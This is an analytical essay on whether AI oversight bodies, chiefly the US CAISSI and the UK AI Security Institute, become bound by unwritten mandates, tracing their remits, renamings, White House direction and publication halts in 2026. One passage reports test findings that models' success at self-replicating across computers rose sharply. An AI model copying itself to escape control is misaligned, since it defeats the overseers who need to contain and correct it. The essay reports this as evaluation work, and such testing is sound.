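# Whether independent AI oversight bodies become bound by informal mandates

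## What it means for an oversight body to be independent, and to be bound

An AI oversight body is an organisation that tests AI systems, reviews how a developer manages their risks, or advises on their release. Some belong to governments, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which dates from 2023. Others are third-party evaluators, which sit outside both the developer and the government, and a few are boards that companies set up to oversee their own products. Many work from short founding texts that leave open questions such as whether the body must examine every product, whether it must publish its findings, and whether a developer must wait for its answer. People fill these gaps with expectations, and a body may come to treat an expectation as a duty even though nobody wrote it down. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because from outside an unwritten duty can look just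 like a habit or an instruction.

A body's remit is what it must, may and may not do under its founding or governing texts. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) identifies three key components of any AI governance institution: its purpose (goals and scope of work), its geographical reach, and its capacity (people and infrastructure).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks in the remit of the government's AI testing centre. They include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security, and representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The list does not require CAISSI to publish results or give it the power to hold up a product.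 People may have good reason to expect either of these from CAISSI, but that reason would have to come from something other than the list.

### Independence in law and in fact

Formal independence is protection from outside direction under a law, charter or contract, such as fixed terms of office or a guaranteed budget. Actual independence is how far a body decides and publishes without outside direction in practice. Either can exist without the other. A minister may hold full power over an institute and leave it alone for years, while board members with ten-year terms may still call the chief executive before each vote.

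Several bodies that people call independent are not independent in law. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes CAISSI as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The US Department of Commerce places the centre inside NIST, one of its agencies, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) more accurately calls it "a Commerce Department unit". In Britain, 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) offered AI companies "independent evaluation" by the AI Security Institute. But the institute describes itself as a directorate of a ministry, and its founding text, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is a policy paper under a minister's name, not an Act of Parliament.

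The Downing Street phrase most naturally means independence from the developers. That is worth having, since a state institute has no models to sell, but it differs from independence from ministers, and readers can easily confuse the two. In the same release, Downing Street announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked the institute to publish a letter that had briefed him on growing AI risks. The request was not improper, but it came from the head of the government to which the institute belongs, and a directorate is badly placed to decline.

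### A panel that only advises

Suppose that a company selling an AI tutor to schools appoints five outside experts to "advise on safety" under a one-page charter. Before the first product launch, the panel sends the company a broadly favourable memo with some criticisms, and the company mentions the memo in its press release. The same thing happens at the next few launches. By the fifth, school purchasing officers are asking the sales staff whether the panel has cleared the product.

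Then the company gives the panel four days to review a new version, and the panel replies that this is too little time to form an opinion. A newspaper reports that the panel has withheld its approval. Two school districts suspend their orders, and the company postpones the launch by three weeks. From then on, the panel gives an opinion before every launch, and the company always waits for it.

Nobody has amended the charter, so the panel's formal role is still only to advise. But its silence now counts as a refusal, which in practice gives it something close to a veto. The panel has acquired an informal mandate, which is an unwritten expectation of what a body must or must not do. The body follows it because departing from it would have bad consequences or would look like a breach. The company, in turn, is now expected to wait. The two expectations should be distinguished because a company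 may stop waiting even while the panel keeps to its mandate.

Mandate drift is the growing gap between a body's remit and its working practice. Drift can happen without an informal mandate. If one member of a panel started writing papers on the electricity use of data centres, practice would move away from the charter, but no one would object if she stopped. An informal mandate can also narrow what a body does. A panel might learn, without anyone writing it down, that it is not supposed to comment on products already on sale.

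### Who holds a body to an unwritten expectation

In the invented case the pressure came from customers and a newspaper, but in general three parties can exert it. Those who appoint and fund a body can replace its members or cut its budget. The companies it examines can refuse to cooperate, above all by withholding pre-deployment access, which is a developer's grant of an unreleased model to an outside body for testing. The public that relies on the body, along with the press and elected representatives who speak for it, can stop believing what the body publishes. This loss of trust takes effect slowly, usually by alarming one of the other two parties.

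The UK's AI Security Institute depends on all three. On its "About" page, it reports government funding of £66 million per financial year, lists pre-deployment access and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches among its resources, and says the purpose of its work is to keep the public safe.

These parties can want incompatible things. In September 2026, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked two leading American developers to withhold their newest models from the UK institute until US officials had tested them. The institute had routinely tested advanced models before release, on a voluntary basis, and the British government and public expected it to do so. Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House request. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a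 parliamentary committee that he lacked access to Anthropic's latest model, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

The gap may have been short. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". That seems right, because a practice that rests on voluntary agreements lasts as long as the developers want it to, or as long as leaving would be worse for them than staying.

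Companies, though, do not always want a weaker examiner, because a developer may value a government test that its customers trust. ABC News reports that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support before members of Congress began to ask, in August 2026, why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

One party can also hold two of the three positions. A company that appoints a board to review its own products is both the appointing party and the party under examination, so only the public is left to exert opposing pressure.

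### Jennings's three questions, and a fourth

How can anyone tell that a body is bound, and not merely in the habit of doing something? Constitutional lawyers have worked on this problem for a long time because much of the British constitution consists of conventions, unwritten rules that officials regard as obligatory although no court enforces them. The monarch, for example, gives assent to every bill that Parliament passes. No monarch has refused since 1708, and everyone would regard a refusal as a breach, but no court would compel the assent. (Courts do sometimes hold public bodies to a promise or a settled practice, under separate legal doctrines.)

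In his textbook *The Law and the Constitution*, first published in 1933, the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings proposed three questions for identifying such a rule: what the precedents are, whether the actors in them believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. He thought a single precedent with a good reason might establish a rule, but a long string of precedents without a reason would not, unless the people concerned had certainly regarded themselves as bound.

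The questions carry over to oversight bodies with some adjustment. Precedents matter only where the body could have acted otherwise, so twelve opinions on twelve launches prove little about a panel that had no other work to do. Evidence of belief has to come from what people wrote or said, in minutes, letters or resignation statements. It is stronger if it dates from before a dispute, because people in trouble have a motive to claim that a rule is binding. To show that there is a reason for the rule, one should be able to name what would go wrong without it, and for whom. In the case of the invented panel, schools cannot test the tutor themselves, so they need a signal from someone who can.

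Jennings's second question is about whether those who follow a rule feel obliged to. The definition of an informal mandate used here is looser than his, because it also covers a body that follows a rule only to avoid the consequences of breaking it. For example, an evaluator might keep quiet about a subject only because a developer would otherwise end its access. Even if it thinks the rule is a bad one, it is no freer to speak. Its motive still matters, because it affects how long the rule will last. An evaluator that acts from fear of losing access will drop the rule as soon as it has another way to get the models, while one that thinks the rule is right probably will not.

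We therefore need to ask a fourth question, about what happened when someone departed from the rule. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), separated social rules from habits on similar grounds. If the members of a group habitually go to the cinema on Saturdays, nobody reproaches one who stays at home, but when someone breaks a rule, others criticize them and regard the criticism as justified. Likewise, if nobody objects when an oversight body departs from a supposed rule, there was probably no rule. Objections may take the form of criticism, a resignation, a lost contract or a delayed product.

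The strongest rules may never be broken, which leaves no departures to examine. Near misses can then serve as evidence, such as a release that a company postponed when it learned that the reviewers needed more time. If there are no near misses either, one can conclude only that the practice is consistent with an informal mandate but has not yet been tested.

### Orders, revisions and capture

An informal mandate differs from a lawful superior's order, though the two are easy to confuse, because no single person can revoke it. The US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page records that on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. NIST staff now write of "SI systems" because the president ordered the change, and a president can revoke the order. There is no need to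 look for a shared sense of obligation behind it. With an informal mandate, the schools would go on expecting the panel's opinion even if the company told them to stop.

Some cases are harder to classify. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report that CNA carried, also based on unnamed officials, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. If he did, their requests to staff are close to ordinary instructions, because the head of the department invited them. If staff instead share findings before publication merely because they sense that the White House would like to see them, they are following an informal mandate. Staff could act the same way in either case, so only evidence about who told whom to do what can distinguish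 the two.

An openly revised remit can also be mistaken for mandate drift. When the UK institute changed its name in 2025 from "Safety" to "Security", a minister explained in the *Letter AI Security Institute* that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks. The institute's written purpose could then change along with its practice, so the change alone is not evidence of drift. But the minister justified it as bringing the institute into line with "public expectations", so an unwritten expectation, real or supposed, was used to argue for a written change.

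That episode also bears on why practice drifts from the written mandate. Stix argues that institutions are difficult to change once established, and one might infer that practice drifts because the text is hard to revise. This is plausible for a body that rests on a treaty or a statute, but much less so for a directorate whose minister can redirect it by letter, or for a company panel with a one-page charter. When the text is this easy to rewrite, a gap between text and practice that persists for years suggests that somebody prefers it. The company in the invented case, for instance, gains the reassurance of an apparent veto without having granted one.

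Capture is the hardest of the lookalikes to distinguish. A captured body serves the industry it oversees instead of its purpose, and it may do so through unwritten understandings that would pass the questions about precedent, belief and cost. The reason for a rule shows whether it reflects capture. Suppose that the panel keeps a security flaw confidential until the company has repaired it. The company wants this, but so do the schools, and the panel could announce the policy publicly. If the panel softened its opinions because bad press annoys the company, it could not announce that policy. An expectation is therefore not capture merely because it comes from industry. Capture can also happen through the government. Critics described by ABC News fear that, under the White House arrangement, CAISSI's findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry".

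### Four things to record for every case

Applying these distinctions to a real body takes the same four pieces of evidence each time:

- **The text:** the wording of the remit in force when the events took place, since later versions may already contain the expectation.
- **The practice:** what the body did, how regularly it did it, and what it stopped doing.
- **A departure and its cost:** who broke with the practice, who objected, and what the person or body that broke with it lost.
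- **Any later codification:** whether someone afterwards wrote the expectation into a statute, charter or contract, and in what form.

A British example has all four. In 1909 the House of Lords had full legal power to reject a budget, but by long-standing convention it did not use that power. That November it rejected one. Two general elections followed in 1910, and the Parliament Act 1911 took away the Lords' power to block money bills. The Act is good evidence that a rule had existed, because it turned into law what most politicians had already thought binding.

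Codification can also contradict an expectation. The tutoring company might rewrite its charter to give the panel thirty days to comment on a product and let the company launch it regardless of the panel's opinion. The charter would then clearly deny the panel a veto, and the veto would survive only if the schools kept refusing to buy products without the panel's approval.

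## The US government's AI testing centre

The US government's centre for testing AI models opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took its present name, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026. It has always been part of NIST and has never had power over developers. During 2026, according to several news reports, White House officials began to direct its work and told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. The public can read few of these instructions, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

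### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a compiled wiki, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was appointed in February 2024, and its initial budget was $10 million. The Commerce Department, not Congress, set up the institute within NIST, which researches measurement and helps industry write voluntary standards. The institute could therefore draw on NIST's powers but had none of its own.

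Although they had no legal duty to do so, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute also joined its British counterpart in a pre-deployment evaluation, which NIST announced on its website.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department, which complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Lutnick had the authority to change the institute's remit, and he did so openly. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the new mission statement made the centre industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

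The AI Action Plan, a White House policy document of July 2025, gave the centre more tasks. According to NIST, the plan directed CAISI to collaborate with leading American developers. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) reproduces another passage, which assigned NIST and CAISI to work with industry to include AI in standards and frameworks for incident response. By March 2026 the centre had condensed its tasks into five focus areas, which NIST (2026) presented to its advisers: spreading the use of AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The five areas do not include telling the public how American models perform.

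In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the agreements cover testing before deployment, assessment afterwards, and targeted research. The magazine adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. The new agreements brought the number of participating developers to at least five.

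The third name almost certainly follows from the president's September order on the term "super intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14434, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* notes that the order did not change existing regulations, contracts or grants. An older version of the centre's mission sentence, which survives on Purdue University's partner page *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, describes the centre as helping to secure "commercial AI systems". NIST's current version replaces this phrase with "commercial SI systems" and otherwise changes only the centre's name.

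### Which of these texts have legal force

| Text | Whom it binds in law | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements that founded the centre (2023) and renamed it (2025) | Nobody outside the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Agreements with developers (2024 and 2026) | At most the parties, who signed voluntarily | The parties |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Nobody directly, since it is a statement of policy | The president |
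| Executive Order 14409 on testing advanced models (June 2026) | Federal agencies | The president |
| Executive Order 14434 on terminology (September 2026) | Federal agencies | The president |

None of these texts gives the director a fixed term, guarantees the budget, or protects a decision to publish, so the centre has no formal independence in the sense used here. A superior who removes a director or keeps a report private breaks no rule in the centre's own texts. For most of the events of 2026, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the person who gave the instruction was in fact a superior, and whether anyone wrote the instruction down.

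A statute could change this, but Congress had not passed one by late November 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the centre into law. On 24 November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Republicans still hoped to pass a bill from that summer, co-written by Obernolte, before a Democratic House convened on 3 January. That bill would establish the centre under the Commerce Department with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

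The bill's prospects are poor to middling. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had drafted with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. Congress could also pass a testing law that does not favour the centre. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill of 10 November that would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service.

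### April and May: a director and a web page

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director and left four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House stepped in to remove him. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the White House asked him to resign. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published on 8 November, says he was "hired and then fired within days". The accounts differ on how he left but agree that he was out within days.

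The motive for the removal is less certain. Transformer and the Journal both connect it to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, but the Journal reports this only as something that "some officials felt". A director without a fixed term has little protection, and a president's staff can generally remove one through the department. The removal therefore looks like a lawful personnel decision, though the initiative apparently came from outside the department that employed him.

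Removing a director who had come from Anthropic may also have established an unwritten rule, such as that the centre's director must have no ties to a company the White House dislikes. This is a single precedent, and nobody has tested it by appointing another director from Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The resignation alone does not show whether an unwritten rule played a part, or which one. In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

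CNA relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. It dated the invitation to six months before 12 October, which puts it in April, at about the time of Burns's removal. If the date is right, the two officials had a claim to direct the centre before any of the disputed instructions of May and June. The source is one senior Commerce Department official, who spoke anonymously and whose department had an interest in showing that it had invited the White House in.

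In May the announcement of the three new agreements disappeared from the web. Transformer says that the Commerce Department took it down without explanation. The Hindustan Times article says that White House officials had told the centre to remove it while they finished an executive order. Anyone could see that the page was gone, but the claim about who ordered its removal relies on unnamed sources. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it went on testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. So this was an informal instruction about publicity, and the centre's remit did not change.

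### The June order and the halt to publication

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Unlike most of what happened to the centre in 2026, the order is public, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The NSA's director would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

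The order does not name CAISI, but the three lead agencies must consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. The order need not conflict with the centre's written remit, which covers "unclassified evaluations" and so leaves room for classified ones elsewhere, but in practice the two overlap. According to the Hindustan Times article, some officials thought the order had assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing, and a national security memo of the same week listed security officials in its section on AI threats but left CAISI out. A president may lawfully assign work in this way, though doing so made the centre less important without changing its written tasks.

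About a week after the signing, the same article reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. The centre's ordinary chain of command runs from the president through the Secretary of Commerce and NIST's director. Cairncross, as National Cyber Director, is outside it, and his job is to advise the president and coordinate cyber policy across agencies. If Lutnick had made him a co-manager in April, the instruction was close to an ordinary order. Otherwise, it was an informal instruction from a powerful official that the Commerce Department chose to follow. No written version has come to light, and the report relies on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross and describing an administration that worked closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied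 the halt.

The halt was also narrower than some accounts suggest. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, more than a month after the reported instruction. This substantial assessment of a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights rated the model's general capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its safeguards as mixed. By mid-November NIST had also announced a CAISSI document on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. The document uses the centre's third name, so it must date from after the September order.

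The halt may have covered only American models, officials may have made an exception for GLM-5.2, or they may have lifted the halt but left the centre with little it was willing to publish. The first explanation seems most likely to me, because the single-model assessments that NIST lists under the CAISI name concern Chinese systems: several DeepSeek models in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, and then GLM-5.2. The centre's remit covers "U.S. and adversary" systems. If it does publish on only one group, the reason could be an unwritten rule against embarrassing American developers. It could equally be confidentiality clauses in the agreements, or that anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission. The practice is consistent with an informal mandate, but the centre has not yet departed from it in a way that would show whether one exists.

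The centre may not have been under an informal mandate to publish in the first place. There were precedents for publishing, and a rule requiring it would make sense because schools, hospitals and small firms cannot run these tests themselves. The Associated Press compares the centre to the government's car safety agency, which crashes vehicles and shares the data with the public. The halt was a departure, and members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, but they wanted an explanation from the administration rather than the centre. Nobody is on record as resigning over the halt, no developer is known to have withdrawn its models, and the centre did not lose its budget. There is also no evidence that its staff felt bound to publish. The public expected the centre to publish, but that expectation was too weak to make it do so once the White House wanted silence.

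### A framework that outsiders have not seen

There is fairly good evidence that the agencies finished the voluntary testing framework at about the time the order required, but none about its contents. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported it as complete in August. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* cites Axios reporting from the same weeks that the White House had met its deadline but had not said what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

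On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the text of the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. Even so, the Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Information had the letter, so its report is better evidence than most of the year's reporting.

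The framework carries out a lawful presidential order, which did not require anyone to publish the framework. It may still have changed the centre's role. CNA described the centre in October as playing "a role" in the administration's testing framework, but without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre runs the tests, helps the NSA with them, or receives a copy of the results. Because one of the governing texts is secret, the evidence for mandate drift is incomplete, and some of what looks like drift may be the centre faithfully following that text.

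### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. An administration can normally reassign officials in this way, and the move would at least make the reporting line visible.

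The Associated Press story of 8 November describes a looser, informal reporting line to a White House office, which it does not identify. Its two sources, both former officials, knew of "ongoing conversations" about the arrangement. The White House did not address specific questions about it and instead spoke of its new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton.

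These may be two accounts of one arrangement, the first from a serving official who favoured it and the second from former officials who may not have. They may also describe separate arrangements, with three people moving formally and the rest of the staff reporting informally. In that case, the three who moved were obeying a superior, while the staff who stayed at NIST were following an informal instruction. If staff kept sending their findings across town after such a request lapsed, that would suggest an informal mandate, but nobody has yet reported this.

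A change of personnel may soon provide some evidence. Cairncross left the administration in November, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as his successor, according to *Pentagon Official Kirsten Davies Named New US National Cyber Director*, an article from the Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News that drew partly on Axios. If the limits on publication came from Cairncross alone, they should loosen unless Davies renews them. If they persist without new instructions, the centre's staff have probably come to treat them as a rule.

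### Whether testing has become a condition of release

Formally, a developer may ignore all of this. Under section 3(c) of the June order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer was deliberate. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before companies sell them.

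Lawyers nonetheless advised their clients to take the voluntary scheme seriously. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* told businesses that participation "may become an industry norm", and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" while stressing how much machinery it set up. Both firms sell compliance advice, and they made these predictions before the framework existed.

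The events of the summer are better evidence. According to MeriTalk, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August after it forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. The senators added that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. They called the process a "black box" and asked for an explanation within 30 days.

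The two cases differ. Transformer describes the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic as an export control. Complying with an export control is a legal obligation, so Anthropic's compliance is not evidence of an unwritten duty to submit to tests. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence of such a duty. There is no report of a legal order, yet the company held the model back, and Transformer writes of the administration "delaying then approving" it, which suggests that the administration had the authority to approve the model.

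Even so, what OpenAI seems to have waited for was the agreement of the White House, and neither account says that it was waiting for test results. The centre had a minor part in both episodes. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the model went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The publication also points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. (The centre might have reported flaws in confidence, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.)

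Some evidence suggests an unwritten expectation that American developers settle a major launch with the White House first. In September, the White House asked two developers to keep new models from British testers until US officials had tested them, which is consistent with such an expectation. The evidence that developers must pass a government test is weaker, and I know of none that they must pass the centre's.

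If a developer released a frontier model without offering it for testing, the government's response would settle whether testing has become a condition of release. No such case is on record since the framework took effect. Weaker evidence would be a launch that a company postponed because the testers needed more time, or an internal launch checklist that lists the government's answer as a requirement. Customers could also make testing a condition. The centre has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, and NIST says that it will support the evaluation of AI at the procurement stage. If agencies stopped buying models that the centre had not evaluated, developers would need the testing to sell to the federal government, even though they needed no licence to release a model.

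In November Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the bill on NSA reviews, argued that voluntary testing could not replace mandatory review, according to MeriTalk. He would have little need for a bill if developers already felt that they had no choice, so his statement counts against a rule on Jennings's second question, whether those involved believe they are bound by one. But he has a bill to promote, and what the developers themselves believe is mostly unknown.

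### Muted findings, or prominence and money

The critics' fear that findings will be muted is part of a wider complaint about secrecy and politics. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role is left for government testers when the largest companies are also being encouraged to build or hire their own. Koepke's question would apply wherever the centre's staff worked, because Trump's voluntary accord with the companies in September relied on them to police themselves.

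Others in the same story expect the centre to gain, arguing that officials who work closer to the president could win it more prominence and perhaps more funding. The British institute's experience lends this view some support. Transformer attributes part of that institute's influence to its chief technology officer also advising the prime minister on AI. In the summer, the US centre tested models, but the people making decisions about them paid little attention. An office that reports to those people might at least be heard.

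Both readings could be true, because a centre could become more influential inside government and quieter outside it, but they predict different things. If the critics are right, the centre will publish nothing damaging about an American model, or a softened draft will turn up. The centre's record in 2026 so far roughly fits the first prediction, although it may not have published many damaging findings about American models before the White House became involved. There are no reports of anyone altering a finding.

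If the optimists are right, the centre's funding should grow, but so far it has not. Its allocation is $10 million a year, the same as the wiki's figure for its initial budget in 2024. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. By either estimate, the American centre is small for the country where most of the leading developers are based. The only large increase under discussion is the $100 million a year in the House bill, which Congress would have to provide regardless of where the centre's officials worked.

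## The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has no more legal power over developers than the American centre, but it plays a larger and more public part in its government's decisions. No Act of Parliament established it or gave it this role. Ministers founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. By the end of 2026 the Prime Minister was reading its conclusions aloud to MPs, and Downing Street had given it a deadline to publish details of new international standards.

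### What the founding texts include and exclude

The UK government launched the institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would test frontier models before and after release and explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. It also said it would make sure developers were not "marking their own homework" on safety, which a reader could easily have taken as a promise of regulation.

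The policy paper of the same month was more careful. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named four areas for the first evaluations: capabilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, societal impacts (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The department also stated that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The institute would not declare any system safe, and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

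These exclusions still allow the institute to give advice, since it can recommend a regulation without determining it. The department ruled out policy recommendations only for the international scientific report on AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead with the institute as secretariat. The paper also lets the institute adjust its activities within its mission, which is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Almost any work on AI fits that mission. Mandate drift would therefore be clear only if the institute did something the paper excludes, such as taking part in a decision to release a model.

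Leading companies had pledged "priority access" to their models to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that became the institute. The department said only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute. Officials were also working out how companies would respond to the institute's findings and act on risks that governments identified. The paper set no penalty for companies that refused to provide access or to respond to those findings and risks.

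### Whether the renaming changed the research

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The press release, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". The same release says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on bias before. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, implied this when he said that its focus "from the start" had been on security. But the 2023 paper had put bias within its scope. (The paper had not mentioned freedom of speech, so in that respect Kyle was taking away something the institute never had.)

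In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" because they were scientists and not politicians. This reason goes beyond priorities, and if staff took it as a general rule, it would prevent much more than work on bias. Testing whether a model spreads false claims about an election, for example, requires somebody to decide which claims are false.

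In a review of its achievements that year, the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with its minister's statement that its work "won't change".

The institute's published research suggests that most of its programme continued. Kyle's release added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Loss of control stayed on the list, and Kyle mentioned it in Munich. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers tests of whether models can copy themselves across computers and whether they can speed up AI research. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates for self-replication in controlled environments rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

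Transformer lists political persuasion among the report's other subjects, alongside cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, but does not list bias. Persuasion was one of the societal impacts in the 2023 paper, so the institute did not abandon that area entirely. In its research agenda, the institute still calls itself a team for "AI safety and security research", which suggests that the staff did not regard the old name as a mistake.

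Kyle was therefore roughly right about what most researchers did day to day, but wrong if he meant that their remit was the same. Hogarth's remark suggests that the institute had not been doing much bias research, and so had little to give up. The policy paper, which the government last updated in January 2024, still lists biased outputs and discrimination. A civil rights group that wanted the institute to test a model for discrimination could cite the paper, and the institute could cite the press release in reply. The press release, which is more recent, would presumably take precedence because it came from the minister in charge.

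### From test results to advice

The government meant the institute's Trends Report, published in December 2025, to give decision-makers data and leave the decisions to them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the Trends Report is "not intended to make policy recommendations" and is not a prediction about the future.

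The separation was never complete, because the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She could present a finding in one job and recommend a response to it in the other. The arrangement ended in September 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she stepped back from both full-time posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, and the government would appoint a new adviser later.

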